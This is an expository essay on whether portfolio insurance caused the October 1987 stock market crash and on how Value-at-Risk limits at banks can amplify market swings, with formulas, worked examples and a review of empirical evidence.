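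The Chicago exchange stopped trading futures at 12:15. That cut most insurers off from the market, and the Dow rose 125 points in the next 45 minutes. When futures trading resumed just after 1:00, insurers started selling again, and the Dow lost almost 100 points in half an hour. This suggests that their selling moved share prices, but the halt also removed the alarming futures quotes from traders' screens, and the two effects are hard to separate. Prices recovered later that afternoon as large companies announced plans to buy back their own shares.

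### The illusion of liquidity

The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms concluded that portfolio insurers had relied on an "illusion of liquidity". The insurers knew that huge, rapid sales on the stock exchange would sharply lower prices, but they had come to believe that the futures market was separate and that they could sell large amounts there quickly and cheaply.

The belief was understandable, since on a typical day traders in Chicago exchanged futures on about twice as much stock as changed hands in New York. But much of that volume came from locals who bought from one customer and sold to the next within minutes, so insurers could infer little from it about how much stock the locals would be willing to keep. On October 19, locals bought 48,487 contracts, nearly a third of the total, but sold almost as many. Their net purchases were 1,743 contracts, about 5% of insurers' net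 sales.

New York's specialists also had limited buying power. The task force estimated that they could have bought at most $3 billion of stock at the start of Monday, and their net purchases that day came to just under $486 million. Arbitrageurs could move selling from futures to shares, but this created no new buyers. That left investors who buy when they think shares are cheap, and they need time to study companies before they commit money.

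The market was liquid enough for one insurer selling alone, but many insurers planned to sell at the same time, and together their strategies required far more buyers than the whole market could supply. The task force compared them to a theater audience running for an exit that could let out only a few people at a time.

The task force had unusually good evidence about who sold. Constan, then an analyst on its staff, recalls that its records named the final customer behind each index futures trade. With such records, the staff could match portfolio insurers' sales to price movements within the day. But they could not observe how prices would have moved without those sales, and economists still disagree about how far portfolio insurance caused the crash.

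In *Portfolio Insurance and the Market Crash*, Rubinstein (1988) accepted that the crash had undermined two preconditions of all such programs, low trading costs and continuous prices, but reported that most programs still kept their clients above the promised minimum, although many performed worse than expected. He had helped to create the product, so this account may be generous. He also thought that differences in performance between programs probably depended more on how much protection they already had in place on the day than on how much they traded. Cautious programs, with perhaps half their stock hedged before the crash, probably did better than more aggressive ones that still had most of their selling to do.

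## Whether portfolio insurance caused the 1987 crash

Heavy selling can accompany a crash without causing much of it. The Brady task force thought that portfolio insurance had done a great deal to cause this one. Its explanation, which became known as the cascade theory, depends on four claims:

1. Bad news in the week before October 19 lowered share prices.
2. Insurers responded with sales large enough to lower prices much further.
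3. Each further fall led insurers, and traders who were watching them, to sell more.
4. Prices would have fallen much less without portfolio insurance.

Official investigators disagreed, mostly about the last three. Staff at the SEC, the US securities regulator, took a middle position, that trading strategies using futures were not the "sole cause" of the decline but had made it faster and worse. The futures regulator and the Chicago exchange were more skeptical. Roberta Karmel, a former SEC commissioner, complained that the official bodies had blamed each other, in an article included in *October 19*, a reading list on the crash (Grundfest, 1988). She called all their studies biased, though she was herself a director of the New York Stock Exchange.

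### The news before the crash

In a 1993 review of the evidence, the economist Peter Fortune estimated how far rising interest rates should have lowered share prices. He used a standard formula in which the price-earnings ratio is 1 / (r − h), where r is the return investors require and h is expected earnings growth. At a ratio of 20, roughly the market's level that September, a rise of 0.1 percentage points in r lowers prices by about 2%. The yield on 30-year government bonds rose by 0.32 points from Tuesday to Friday, which implies a fall of 6.4%, but the market fell about 10%.

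Monday is harder to explain, since, as Fischer Black observed, no sensational headline had set off the crash. Fortune cites a study of more than 6,000 companies, which found that insiders bought unusually large amounts of their own companies' shares that October and sold unusually few. Few people seem to have been thinking about the tax on takeovers, which the task force named as a trigger. Shiller surveyed investors right after the crash and reports in *Portfolio Insurance and Other Investor Fashions* (1988) that none of 605 individuals and only three of 284 institutions mentioned the tax.

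### Whether the sales were large enough

In *Comments on the Market Crash*, Leland and Rubinstein (1988) pointed out that portfolio insurers' sales on October 19 were only 0.2% of the value of the US stock market. They doubted that selling one share in every 500 could lower prices by 20%. Most economists then thought that selling 1% of a company lowered its price by 1% at most. Even Gabaix and Koijen's much larger estimate, a 5% drop for every 1% sold, would explain a drop of only 1% that day.

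Kyle and Obizhaeva (2023), in *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, argue that economists had extrapolated wrongly from single stocks to the whole market. They describe trading as a series of "bets", independent decisions to buy or sell that may each involve many orders. A new bet arrives about every four minutes in one of the smaller S&P 500 stocks and about every second in the market as a whole, or 225 times as often. Selling 5% of a day's volume in index futures is therefore like selling 5% of that stock's daily volume every day for 225 days.

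Their formula is

fall = 1 − exp[−0.0005 × (D / D\*)^(1/3) × (σ / σ\*)^(4/3) × X]

where D is the value of a day's trading, σ the daily volatility, and X the sales as a percentage of a day's trading. D\* and σ\* are the values for the smaller stock, $40 million and 2%. Kyle and Obizhaeva derived the constant from more than 400,000 orders in individual US stocks between 2001 and 2005.

Insurers sold $13.75 billion of shares and futures from October 15 to October 20, so X is about 67. D / D\* is about 790 after adjusting for inflation, and its cube root is 9.2. Volatility had been 1.35% a day, which makes the third term 0.59. The formula then gives 0.18, or a fall of about 17%. The Dow actually fell 32% from October 14 to its low on October 20. The estimate drops to 12% if volatility and volume come from a longer period before the crash, and to 10% if insurers' purchases are also subtracted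 from their sales.

The estimate shows that insurers' sales could have caused a large fall, but it is a poor measure of how large. Kyle and Obizhaeva assume that impact grows in proportion to the amount sold, and they acknowledge that the square-root law makes crashes much harder to explain. The other models they tried gave falls of 2% or less. Their formula came close for a French bank's forced sales in January 2008 (11% predicted, 9% actual), but it predicts a fall of 46% for the last week of October 1929, when prices fell 25%, and only 6% for a large sale of futures on October 22, 1987, when the price dropped 22%. Kyle had also worked for the Brady task force, which is another reason for caution.

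The Chicago exchange's committee of inquiry, which included Myron Scholes, raised a different objection in its *Final Report of the Committee of Inquiry* (Miller, Hawke and colleagues, 1988). It calculated that other investors had sold three to five times as much as portfolio insurers on October 19. But some of those investors sold because they expected the insurers to sell. The committee acknowledged that fear of insurers' future sales may have caused at least as much of the frantic selling as their actual sales. Black also thought that the few very large sellers that day, including mutual funds whose customers wanted their money back, all used strategies of selling after prices fell.

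### Whether the sales matched the falls

If portfolio insurers' sales drove prices down, their heaviest selling should have coincided with the steepest falls. The *Final Report on Stock Index Futures and Cash Market Activity* (1988), by staff at the CFTC, the futures regulator, compared the two using half-hourly records. On Friday, October 16, insurers and similar hedgers sold throughout the day, but their sales were not especially heavy when share prices fell most. On Monday, they sold futures persistently, but the peaks and lulls in their selling did not match the periods when futures prices were weakest or recovering. Index arbitrage, which supposedly carried the selling pressure from futures to the New York stock market, shrank after 2:00, before the worst of the decline.

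In a statistical test requested by the Chicago committee, the exchange's staff compared price changes over 15-minute intervals on Monday and Tuesday with the trades of pension funds and broker-dealers, and found no reliable relation. Fortune describes a related test by the economist Gary Santoni, who used minute-by-minute prices for October 19. In a cascade, price changes in each market must lead to changes in the other. Santoni found that changes in futures prices tended to come before changes in share prices, but that changes in share prices did not lead to later changes in futures prices.

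These tests are evidence against a simple mechanical cascade, in which each sale lowers the price and the lower price promptly causes the next sale, but they are weaker evidence against a slower one. Insurers were days behind on their sales and other traders sold ahead of them, so the price could fall well before an insurer's order arrived. Two days also contain only about 50 intervals of 15 minutes, so few that other events could have hidden a real effect. New York also reported many trades late on Monday, which could have scrambled the order of the price changes in Santoni's test.

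The SEC staff cited three ten-minute periods between 1:00 and 2:00 on Monday that seemed to support the cascade explanation. In each, portfolio insurance and index arbitrage together made up more than 60% of the volume in S&P 500 stocks. Miller and colleagues rightly objected that choosing the busiest minutes proves little, since trades happen one at a time and there must have been shorter intervals when the figure was close to 100%.

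### How hidden sales can look like bad news

Leland and Rubinstein's article did not entirely reject the case against their product. They found two explanations for the crash plausible, a market panic and the trades of a few large sellers, and said that accepting either meant rejecting the standard model of markets. They wrote that a better model would account for the limited pool of investors available at any one time.

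*Market liquidity, hedging, and crashes* (Gennotte and Leland, 1990) models a market in which investors use prices to infer what other people know. This is sensible because well-informed investors sell when they learn something bad, but investors misread the price when the sellers are hedgers following a rule and nobody can tell.

As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose buyers will absorb a sale of 1% of the market if the price is 0.5% below what they think shares are worth.

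1. If everyone knows that the sale comes from a hedging rule, buyers do not change their view of what shares are worth. The price falls by 0.5%.
2. If buyers see only a falling price, they suspect that someone knows something. Suppose they treat 90% of any fall as a sign that shares are worth less.
3. A fall of 0.5% then leaves a discount of only 0.05%, and nobody buys. The price has to fall by 5%, at which point buyers think shares are worth 4.5% less and have the 0.5% discount they want.
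4. Insurers sell more because the price has fallen by 5%, and buyers misread those sales too.

Selling 1% of the market therefore lowers the price ten times as far when the reason is hidden. If buyers treated 98% of a fall as news, selling 1% of the market would lower the price by 25%. Insurers with 2% of the market, selling 2% of their shares for each 1% fall, would then have a feedback factor of 1. The price would jump to a much lower level, stopping only when the insurers had little left to sell or new buyers arrived. Gennotte and Leland find that such jumps can occur "even with relatively little hedging". This answers the objection about one share in 500, although a model can only show that the mechanism is possible.

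The main assumption of Gennotte and Leland's model fits October 1987 only partly. Portfolio insurance was no secret by then, and some trading firms could roughly predict the insurers' sales. But according to Carlson, the SEC staff thought that other investors could not judge accurately how much selling the models required, and that this made them less willing to buy. Many of the people Shiller surveyed said they had reacted to price movements more than to any particular news. Gennotte and Leland's buyers behave this way, but so would people in an ordinary panic. Rubinstein continued to defend market rationality, but he argued in *Rational Markets* (2000) that a realistic definition had to let investors be uncertain about each other.

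The economist Sanford Grossman explained why a copied option hides information that a traded one reveals. When many investors want protection and buy puts, the price of puts rises. Everyone can see the higher price, so some investors decide to do without protection, and others set money aside to buy shares after a fall. An investor who copies a put buys nothing in advance, so nobody sees the demand for protection until the selling starts. Miller and colleagues cite Grossman's work and agree that traded options might have avoided some of these problems, but strict limits on the size of option positions had discouraged insurers from using them. Traded options would not have removed the selling entirely, because dealers who sell puts often hedge by selling shares or futures as prices fall. (Insurers could also have announced their trades in advance, an idea that later became a proposal for reform.)

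### Whether prices would have crashed anyway

Share prices fell in many countries where hardly anyone used portfolio insurance. *Stock market crashes, Precursors and Replicas* reports that 19 of 23 industrial countries had declines of more than 20% in local currency in October 1987. Declines across the 23 ranged from 11% in Austria to 46% in Hong Kong. The Los Angeles Times (1988) noted that New York's decline was one of the smallest anywhere. The economist Richard Roll concluded that each market had mostly responded in its normal way to a worldwide movement. He found no significant relation between the size of a country's fall and whether it had trading in index futures or options.

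Fortune points out that Roll did not explain why investors everywhere became so much more pessimistic at the same time. The worldwide fall could have started in New York. Asian markets outside Japan were the first to fall sharply on October 19, but by then US shares had already lost about 10% in three days, and portfolio insurers had sold on each of those days. Several markets without insurers then fell further than the US market, which is harder to explain and seems to be the best evidence against giving portfolio insurance most of the blame.

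The CFTC staff added that prices failed to recover after the selling stopped. On October 26, the Dow closed only 55 points above its close on the day of the crash. If forced sales alone had pushed shares below their value, investors should have rushed to buy them. But prices can stay low if the sellers do not buy back in, and many funds were giving up portfolio insurance. Buyers who had mistaken hedging sales for a sign of bad news might also have needed more than a week to change their minds.

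Shiller asked whether the users of portfolio insurance would have sold without it. In his survey, 5.5% of institutions said they used it, while 10.2% had some kind of stop-loss policy, a plan to sell after losses reach a set point. Such policies were about as common among wealthy individuals. Leland himself had written in 1980 that old rules of thumb, such as "cut your losses", came close to the best strategy for certain investors. Shiller concluded that portfolio insurance had mainly formalized an old habit, so the amount its users sold was a poor measure of its effect.

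Shiller's percentages count institutions, so they are a poor guide to the amount of money involved, and three firms made most of the portfolio insurers' futures sales on October 19. He also allowed that portfolio insurance might have been a fad whose promoters persuaded more investors to adopt stop-loss policies. He searched business periodicals and found one reference to portfolio insurance from 1980 and 41 from 1986.

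Portfolio insurance may also have led pension funds to hold more shares before the crash. Miller and colleagues thought this effect was small. Even if pension funds had moved $30 billion into shares because they felt protected, that would have been only 5% of the roughly $600 billion that US shares gained between January and August. But this comparison assumes that each dollar invested raised the market's value by only one dollar. If each dollar raised it by five, as Gabaix and Koijen estimate, the same $30 billion would account for a quarter of the gain.

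### Option prices after the crash

Traders often describe an option's price by its implied volatility, the value of σ at which the Black–Scholes formula gives that price. For options on the S&P 100, an index of large US companies, Carlson's figures show implied volatility rising from about 25% before the crash to around 150% on October 20. It then settled near 50% for the rest of the year.

The lasting change was in how options were priced relative to each other. If Black–Scholes is right, every option on an index with the same expiry date should have the same implied volatility, and before the crash this was roughly true. Afterwards, puts with low strike prices, which pay only after a large fall, had higher implied volatilities than the rest. This pattern, called the volatility skew, has persisted. It can make protection against a large fall much more expensive. When a share trades at $100,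 a one-year put with a strike price of $80 costs $1.19 at a volatility of 20% and $3.53 at 30%, ignoring interest.

The skew is strong evidence that investors no longer trusted the formula's assumptions of smooth prices and constant volatility. But a crash with any cause could have produced it. Part of the skew may also be unrelated to the 1987 crash, since companies with debt become riskier as their shares fall, and many funds want to buy puts while few investors want to sell them.

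### How much of the fall to assign to insurers

If Kyle and Obizhaeva's main estimate is right, the Dow would have fallen by about 18% without the insurers' sales, instead of 32%. Their lowest estimate implies a fall of about 25%, and the older models imply about 31%. None of these figures includes sales by people trying to sell before the insurers did, and including them would raise the insurers' share of the blame. The falls in foreign markets suggest a lower share. Portfolio insurance probably made the crash considerably worse and may have caused as much as half of the fall, but the evidence is too weak to rule out a much smaller effect.

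There is better evidence that portfolio insurers disrupted the market they relied on. On October 19, the S&P 500 fell about 20% and its futures fell 29%. News about companies or interest rates should have affected both almost equally, because they represent the same shares. Delayed openings cannot explain the gap in the afternoon, because all but six of the 500 stocks were trading by noon, as Fortune notes. Since portfolio insurers sold mostly futures, the gap suggests that the price-taker assumption had failed for them.

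## Value-at-Risk and the assumption that risk comes from outside

Portfolio insurers needed to find buyers at every price as the market fell. Banks that control their risk with Value-at-Risk (VaR) rely, less visibly, on the volatility they measure in past prices staying roughly the same however they respond to it. This assumption is nearly true for a single bank, but VaR has spread further than portfolio insurance ever did, partly because regulators built it into the rules for banks.

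### What VaR measures

Every VaR figure comes with a probability and a period. If a portfolio has a ten-day VaR of $10 million at the 99% level, it should lose more than $10 million in about one ten-day period in 100. VaR does not measure how large the loss could be in that one period, so a portfolio that would lose $11 million can have the same VaR as one that would lose $500 million.

Banks estimate VaR from past returns, by methods that Jorion (2002), in *Fallacies about the effects of market risk management systems*, describes. In historical simulation, a bank applies the price changes of each of the last 250 trading days to the portfolio it holds today and ranks the results. Only two or three days in 250 should be worse than the 99% one-day VaR, so the estimate depends heavily on a few bad days. Another common method assumes that returns follow a bell curve, on which a loss exceeds 2.33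 standard deviations 1% of the time. Then

VaR = 2.33 × σ × √T × W

where σ is the daily volatility, T the number of days and W the value of the position. The square root is right only if each day's return is independent of the day before.

The bank also has to decide how quickly to forget old data. One popular method updates the variance, which is the square of the volatility, every day:

new variance = λ × old variance + (1 − λ) × (latest return)²

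JP Morgan's RiskMetrics system, launched in 1994, used a λ of 0.94, which makes the average observation about 17 trading days old. A λ of 0.992 raises that to 125 trading days, or half a year.

Jorion tested the bell-curve method on US shares, US government bonds and the dollar's exchange rate with the German mark from 1980 to 2001, using a year of data at a time. Losses exceeded the 99% VaR on 1.5% to 1.9% of days, rather than the expected 1%. This error would have hurt a bank even if no other bank used VaR. When many banks use it, they face a further problem because their own trades affect the returns they will use for their next risk estimates.

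### How VaR became a capital rule

Wall Street firms began using VaR in the late 1980s, according to Llacay and Peffer's *Impact of value-at-risk models on market stability*. Regulators followed in the 1990s. The Basel Committee, which drafts standards for bank supervisors around the world, had agreed in 1988 that banks should hold capital of at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets. In 1996 it amended the agreement to let banks use their own models to measure market risk, the risk of losses from price changes, according to Daníelsson's *On the Feasibility of Risk Based Regulation* (2003). Banks could calculate their required capital this way from the end of 1997.

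Under the 1996 rule, a bank needed capital equal to the larger of yesterday's ten-day 99% VaR and at least three times the average VaR over the last 60 trading days. Jorion shows that the multiplied average is nearly always larger, because yesterday's VaR would have to jump to more than three times its earlier level to exceed it. The bank also had to use at least a year of data with an average age of six months or more, which ruled out the fast version of RiskMetrics.

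The Basel Committee has since replaced VaR as the basis for this charge with expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst few percent of cases, although some countries have been slow to adopt the change. Supervisors still use VaR to check banks' models against their actual results, and banks still use it to set traders' limits.

### How a limit becomes an order to sell

Suppose a bank has capital of 10 and must keep its ten-day 99% VaR at or below 10. With a daily volatility of 1%, the VaR is 2.33 × 1% × √10, or 7.4% of the position. The bank can therefore hold a position of at most about 136.

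Now the price falls by 2% and the bank's estimate of volatility doubles. The position is worth 133, and the loss has cut the bank's capital to 7.3. VaR is now 14.7% of the position, so the limit is about 49, and the bank has to sell 63% of what it has left. Either change alone would have forced a large sale:

| What happens | New limit | Bank must sell |
|---|---|---|
| The price falls by 2% | 99 | 26% of its position |
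| The volatility estimate doubles | 68 | 50% |
| Both | 49 | 63% |

In the earlier invented example, funds sold 2% of their holdings for each 1% fall in price. This bank sells about 13% for each 1% fall, even if its volatility estimate stays the same, because it holds assets worth almost 14 times its capital. If such banks owned US shares, and selling 1% of the market lowered prices by 5%, the feedback factor *g* would reach 1 when they held only about 1.6% of the market. If the volatility estimate also doubled, 0.6% would be enough. But banks trade many other assets, and the price impact of selling those may be quite different.

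A 2% fall would rarely double the estimate on its own. With a λ of 0.94 (the fast method), one such day raises it from 1% to 1.09%, and ten in a row raise it to 1.54%. With a λ of 0.992 (the slow method), ten in a row raise it only to 1.11%. Doubling the estimate in one day would take a price move of about 7% under the fast method and 19% under the slow one. The fast method gives the bank an earlier warning but also causes it to sell sooner.

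The limit allows larger positions when markets are calm. If volatility drops to 0.5%, the same capital of 10 supports a position of 271. *Balance Sheet Capacity and Endogenous Risk* (Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand, 2011) expresses this as a rule that leverage equals 1 divided by the VaR of each dollar of assets. The rule is procyclical, meaning it permits more risk in calm markets and forces cuts in stressed ones. Purchases in calm markets push prices up, which adds to banks' capital and lets them buy more. In a short summary of their work, the three economists cite a traders' description of the resulting path of prices as "going up by the escalator but down by the elevator".

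### Risk as a fixed point

The 2011 paper builds a whole market out of banks with such limits. It works as follows:

1. Banks expect a certain volatility. They care only about expected returns over the next moment and not about risk, so they hold as much as their VaR limit allows.
2. Other investors, such as households and pension funds, buy more when the price is lower and less when volatility is higher. Random shocks to their demand are the only outside events.
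3. A bad shock lowers the price. Banks lose capital and have to sell, which lowers the price again. Their expectation of volatility also changes, and with it the limit.
4. Actual volatility therefore combines the outside shocks with the effects of the banks' trades. If it differs from what the banks expected, they revise their expectations and trade differently, which produces yet another volatility.
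5. In equilibrium, the volatility that banks expect leads to trades that produce exactly that volatility.

Danielsson and colleagues solve for this fixed point. When there is one risky asset, the volatility is

σ = σ₀ × w × e^(−w) × Ei(w), with w = α²δ / V

Here σ₀ is the volatility that the outside shocks would cause if there were no banks, V is the banks' total capital, and α is the multiple of volatility in the VaR limit (2.33 in the one-day formula above). δ measures how much the other investors are willing to buy, so w compares the size of the other investors with the size of the banks. Ei is the exponential integral, a standard tabulated function.

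With the values that Danielsson and colleagues use for their charts (σ₀ = 40% a year, α = 5, δ = 0.5), the formula gives:

| Banks' capital (V) | Yearly volatility |
|---|---|
| 25 | 6% |
| 12.5 | 28% |
| 6.25 | 54% |
| 4.2 | 59% |
| 2.5 | 54% |
| 1.25 | 45% |
| 0 | 40% |

The outside shocks are the same in every row. Banks with plenty of capital absorb risk that others want to shed, so volatility is much lower than the 40% it would be without them. As their capital shrinks, a lower price makes them sell when an ordinary investor would buy, and volatility rises well above 40%. When they have almost no capital left, they are too small to affect the market, and volatility returns to 40%.

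The table complicates the idea that wide use makes a risk model dangerous. Large banks that all follow VaR limits calm the market until they suffer losses. The danger is greatest in the middle, where the banks are short of capital but still large enough to move prices. In *Endogenous and Systemic Risk*, Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand (2013) say they chose the values only to give roughly realistic results for risky shares, so the shape of the curve is more reliable than the percentages.

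The banks in this model also predict volatility exactly. The harm comes from the limit, because no bank considers how its sales affect the others. Real risk models also mismeasure risk, because they assume that traders' actions do not affect it. Danielsson and colleagues expect such models to underestimate risk in calm periods and overestimate it in a crisis.

### Why unrelated assets fall together

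A VaR limit applies to a whole portfolio, so a loss on one asset can force a bank to sell another. Suppose the bank with capital of 10 holds equal amounts of two uncorrelated assets, A and B, each with a daily volatility of 1%. Because the risks partly cancel, it can hold about 96 of each, or 192 in total.

Bad news then lowers the price of A by 5%. The bank loses 4.8, nearly half its capital, and its limit falls to 50 of each asset, so it sells 41 of A and 46 of B. The price of B falls on the same day as A's, even though there was no bad news about B, because the same banks own both.

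The next risk estimate will include that day. If the bank raises its estimate of the correlation from 0 to 0.5, the limit drops by another 18%, and the bank has to sell again. Diversification had allowed a portfolio of 192, compared with 136 for a single asset, but this benefit shrinks after the losses it was supposed to soften. Danielsson and colleagues find the same effect in the version of their model with several assets, where returns become correlated when capital is low, even though the outside shocks to each asset are independent.

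### The same market with and without the rule

Economists cannot rerun a real crisis without VaR, so Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand (2004) simulated a market with and without a VaR limit on traders in *The impact of risk regulation on price dynamics*. They found that with the limit, prices were lower on average, volatility was higher and liquidity was lower, and that these effects were strongest in a crisis. An earlier version, *Asset Price Dynamics with Value-at-Risk Constrained Traders*, reports that price slumps were also deeper and lasted longer with the limit.

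The traders in this simulation estimated risk from past returns, as real banks do, so they did not foresee the effects of their own selling. The simulation is therefore closer than the later model to a case where using a risk model undermines its own assumption. Its results could still depend on how the simulated traders behave.

Llacay and Peffer reached a similar result with a rather different design. Some of their traders buy shares that look cheap and others follow trends, and a market maker moves the price in proportion to the gap between buy and sell orders. All the traders must cut their positions when VaR exceeds a limit. When enough traders reach the limit together, their sales raise volatility and push others over the limit, which Llacay and Peffer call "VaR cycles". These cycles are more common when traders estimate volatility over a short period, which fits the arithmetic of λ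 above.

### Banks that share a risk system

Avinash Persaud, then at State Street Bank, had made the same argument without equations. In *Sending the Herd off the Cliff Edge* (Persaud, 2000), he observed that investors tend to herd into the same assets and that regulators were encouraging banks to manage risk in the same way. Many banks limited their "daily earnings at risk", a one-day VaR. When volatility rises, the banks closest to their limits sell an asset that many others also own. Their sales raise volatility and correlations further, so more banks reach their limits and sell too. Persaud thought that when investors herd, stricter rules of this kind could make a crisis worse, as could greater transparency.

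A common risk system may also help push banks into the same assets. Assets whose prices have been stable have a low VaR, so every bank that uses the same data can hold more of them. *Liquidity Black Holes* (Persaud, 2002) describes how market-sensitive risk systems were spreading from banks to other financial institutions, which might otherwise have bought what the banks were selling.

Jorion objected that shared models would cause a spiral only if the banks all held the same positions. If one bank had to sell an asset while another had to buy it, they could trade with each other and the price would hardly move. This is a fair objection to any claim that shared models are enough to cause a spiral, but it doesn't rule out a spiral when banks are crowded into the same assets. The evidence on such crowding comes from banks' actual trading results.

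### Margin and the traders who supply liquidity

A trader with no VaR limit can face a similar limit from a lender. *Market Liquidity and Funding Liquidity* (Brunnermeier and Pedersen, 2009) studies traders who make markets more liquid by buying when others need to sell, but who need borrowed money to do it. In an example from Brunnermeier and Pedersen's slides, a trader buys a $100 share with $90 of borrowed money and $10 of margin, so a trader with $1,000 can buy 100 shares.

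Suppose the price falls to $98. The trader has lost $200 and can support only 80 shares with the remaining $800, so he or she must sell 20. Brunnermeier and Pedersen call this a loss spiral, because the sale lowers the price and causes further losses. If the lender also reacts to the fall by raising the margin to $20 a share, the trader can keep only 40 shares and must sell 60. This starts a margin spiral, in which falling liquidity raises margins and higher margins leave traders less able to supply liquidity.

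In the feedback factor, a VaR limit mainly raises *s*, the amount users sell after a fall. The margin spiral can also raise *m*, because the traders who have to sell are the ones who would normally buy. A market can then become illiquid suddenly, because liquidity that is already low is very sensitive to any further loss of funding. Brunnermeier and Pedersen show that futures margins rose within days of the October 19, 1987 crash.

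The spiral does not always occur. A lender who knew that a price had dropped only because someone sold to raise cash would consider the share safer at the lower price and could ask for less margin. Margins become destabilizing when lenders cannot distinguish such a sale from one caused by bad news, the same confusion that made hidden hedging dangerous in Gennotte and Leland's model.

### What the models assume

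In the 2011 model, banks always hold as many assets as they are allowed to, so any loss forces a sale. A real bank can keep spare capital so that it doesn't have to sell immediately, and Jorion says that commercial banks held far more capital than the minimum. But banks also set VaR limits for individual traders, and those limits can force sales even when the bank as a whole is not in difficulty.

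How quickly banks adjust also matters. Banks in the model adjust at once, whereas the 1996 rule averaged VaR over 60 days and required long histories. Jorion points out that banks also had to use the same VaR forecasts for the rule and for their own management. Together, these requirements slow banks' sales and give buyers more time to arrive, but they also make banks' methods more alike, which was Persaud's concern.

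The models also restrict who can buy. In the 2011 paper, investors other than banks want less of a risky asset when volatility rises, just as the banks start selling. Investors with cash and long horizons could weaken the spiral by buying anyway. Banks could also raise new capital, though Danielsson and colleagues reasonably doubt that many could raise it quickly during a crisis.

Other theorists have reached the opposite conclusion about similar rules. Jorion cites a model by the economist Suleyman Basak in which market volatility falls as more investors use portfolio insurance. Daníelsson attributes the difference to the form of the constraint. If so, whether such rules raise or lower volatility depends on modelling choices, and economists cannot determine from theory alone how dangerous VaR limits are.

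The comparison with an unregulated market can also make the limits look worse than they are. Without limits, banks might take so much risk that one failure brings down the rest. Daníelsson describes a model he built with Jean-Pierre Zigrand that includes this danger. In it, VaR limits can make a system-wide collapse less likely, but they raise volatility and reduce liquidity. If every institution has a limit, there may be no price at which anyone can buy, so some institutions must be exempt. But Daníelsson and Zigrand also find that exempting too many can make a collapse more likely.

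## Evidence that Value-at-Risk limits amplify market swings

VaR limits amplify market swings only if banks cut their leverage when measured risk rises, they do so because of the limits, and the resulting sales move prices. There is good evidence that leverage falls when measured risk rises. The evidence that VaR limits are the cause is mixed, and the evidence that the sales move prices is mostly indirect.

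### Leverage and measured risk

A bank that wants less leverage can raise capital or shrink its balance sheet. In *Procyclical Leverage and Value-at-Risk*, Adrian and Shin (2014) examined the balance sheets of US securities dealers from 1990 to 2012 and found that they nearly always reduced leverage by shrinking. When dealers' assets changed by $1 billion in a quarter, their debt changed by almost exactly $1 billion and their capital hardly changed. Leverage therefore rose as dealers grew and fell as they shrank.

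To see whether VaR could explain this, Adrian and Shin collected the VaR figures published by eight large US firms: five investment banks and three commercial banks with big trading businesses. They divided VaR by total assets to get VaR per dollar of assets. This ratio was stable from 2001 until early 2007, then rose during the financial crisis by more than five of its pre-2007 standard deviations. Leverage fell by more than five of its own standard deviations between the second and fourth quarters of 2008, while the ratio of VaR to capital barely changed. This is roughly what Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand's leverage rule predicts.

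Under the exact rule, a bank halves its leverage when the VaR of each dollar of assets doubles. Adrian and Shin's regressions over the whole period, which use 185 quarterly observations of the five investment banks, imply a cut of only 23 to 28%. The relation was close to the exact rule only during the crisis, from the third quarter of 2007 to the end of 2009.

Part of the relation is also arithmetic, because total assets appear in both measures. If a bank borrows $100 billion to buy safe bonds that add little to its VaR, its leverage rises and its VaR per dollar of assets falls, even if nobody at the bank pays attention to VaR. The implied volatility of the banks' shares avoids this problem because it comes from option prices. Earlier changes in implied volatility had a correlation of −0.31 with growth in leverage, about the same as the −0.33 for VaR per dollar of assets. The link between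 risk and leverage therefore seems real but modest.

The result also depends on using accounting values. If share prices determine the value of a bank's capital, leverage rises in a downturn because the shares lose value faster than the debt. Adrian and Shin prefer accounting values because they want to know how much banks lend. Accounting values also make sense for studying forced sales, which depend on what banks hold.

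### Whether VaR limits cause the cuts

In Adrian and Shin's model, lenders can impose what amounts to a VaR limit without a regulator or risk manager setting one. A bank can buy good assets or worse ones that return less on average but have a larger chance of a big gain. The owners keep the gains while lenders bear much of the losses, so the owners of a bank with a lot of debt are tempted to buy the worse assets. Lenders respond by capping the bank's debt. Under fairly general conditions, the cap that suits them keeps the bank's probability of failure constant in good times and bad, as a VaR limit would, so they make the bank shrink when assets become riskier.

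If this is right, banks would have cut leverage in 2008 even if nobody had invented VaR. Adrian and Shin's strongest reported correlation, −0.52, is between growth in leverage and changes in the cost of insuring a bank's debt against default, which reflects how worried lenders are. The difference between this and the −0.33 for VaR could be chance in such a short sample. The timing also suggests that VaR was not the only cause. Because banks estimate VaR from past data, VaR per dollar of assets did not peak until June 2009, but leverage had already dropped sharply by the end of 2008. Managers who had just lost a lot of money might also have reduced risk on their own judgment. Their sales would have harmed the market just as much, but abolishing VaR limits would not have prevented them.

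Jorion doubted that the 1996 capital rule could force rapid sales, because it uses a 60-day average of VaR. If a bank's VaR doubles overnight and stays there, that average is only 17% higher after ten trading days. He also argued that banks' trading positions differed too much for them to behave as a herd. Studies by Jeremy Berkowitz, James O'Brien and their co-authors supported him for the years before the crisis. They found that large US banks' VaR figures were conservative, so losses exceeded them less often than expected, and that the figures were only weakly correlated across banks.

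Later work by O'Brien and Paweł Szerszeń found that a simple formula that updates volatility daily often outperformed banks' own models (cited in Abboud, Anderson and colleagues, 2021, *Banks' Backtesting Exceptions during the COVID-19 Crisis*). A bank whose VaR responds slowly to changes in volatility has less reason to sell quickly.

These findings are good evidence against VaR spirals in ordinary markets. They are weaker evidence against spirals in a crisis, because a low average correlation over several years doesn't rule out a few weeks when all the banks lose money together. A bank's limits on its own traders can also take effect much faster than the capital rule.

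### Japanese government bonds in 2003

The yield on ten-year Japanese government bonds rose from 0.43% in June 2003 to above 1.1% in early July and 1.675% in September, according to GlobalCapital's *Where now for JGBs?* A rise of this size lowers the price of a ten-year bond by roughly 12%. In Japan, the episode is known as the "VaR shock".

The usual explanation is that volatility pushed banks over their VaR limits. Macrosynergy's *Quantitative easing and "VaR shocks"* quotes a 2013 market analysis reporting that the 60-day standard deviation of daily yield changes rose from 0.02 percentage points to more than 0.07. A bank that relied on this measure and was already at its limit would have had to sell more than 70% of its bonds. In this account, selling led to more selling until yields were high enough to attract buyers who did not follow VaR.

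*VaRショックについて* ("On the VaR Shock"; Hattori, 2023) reviews who sold Japanese government bonds during the shock. Japan's large city banks had been buying them earlier in the year but cut their holdings in June, August and September. Regional banks hardly changed theirs. These figures may understate how much risk the banks shed, since a bank can use derivatives to protect itself against rising yields without selling bonds.

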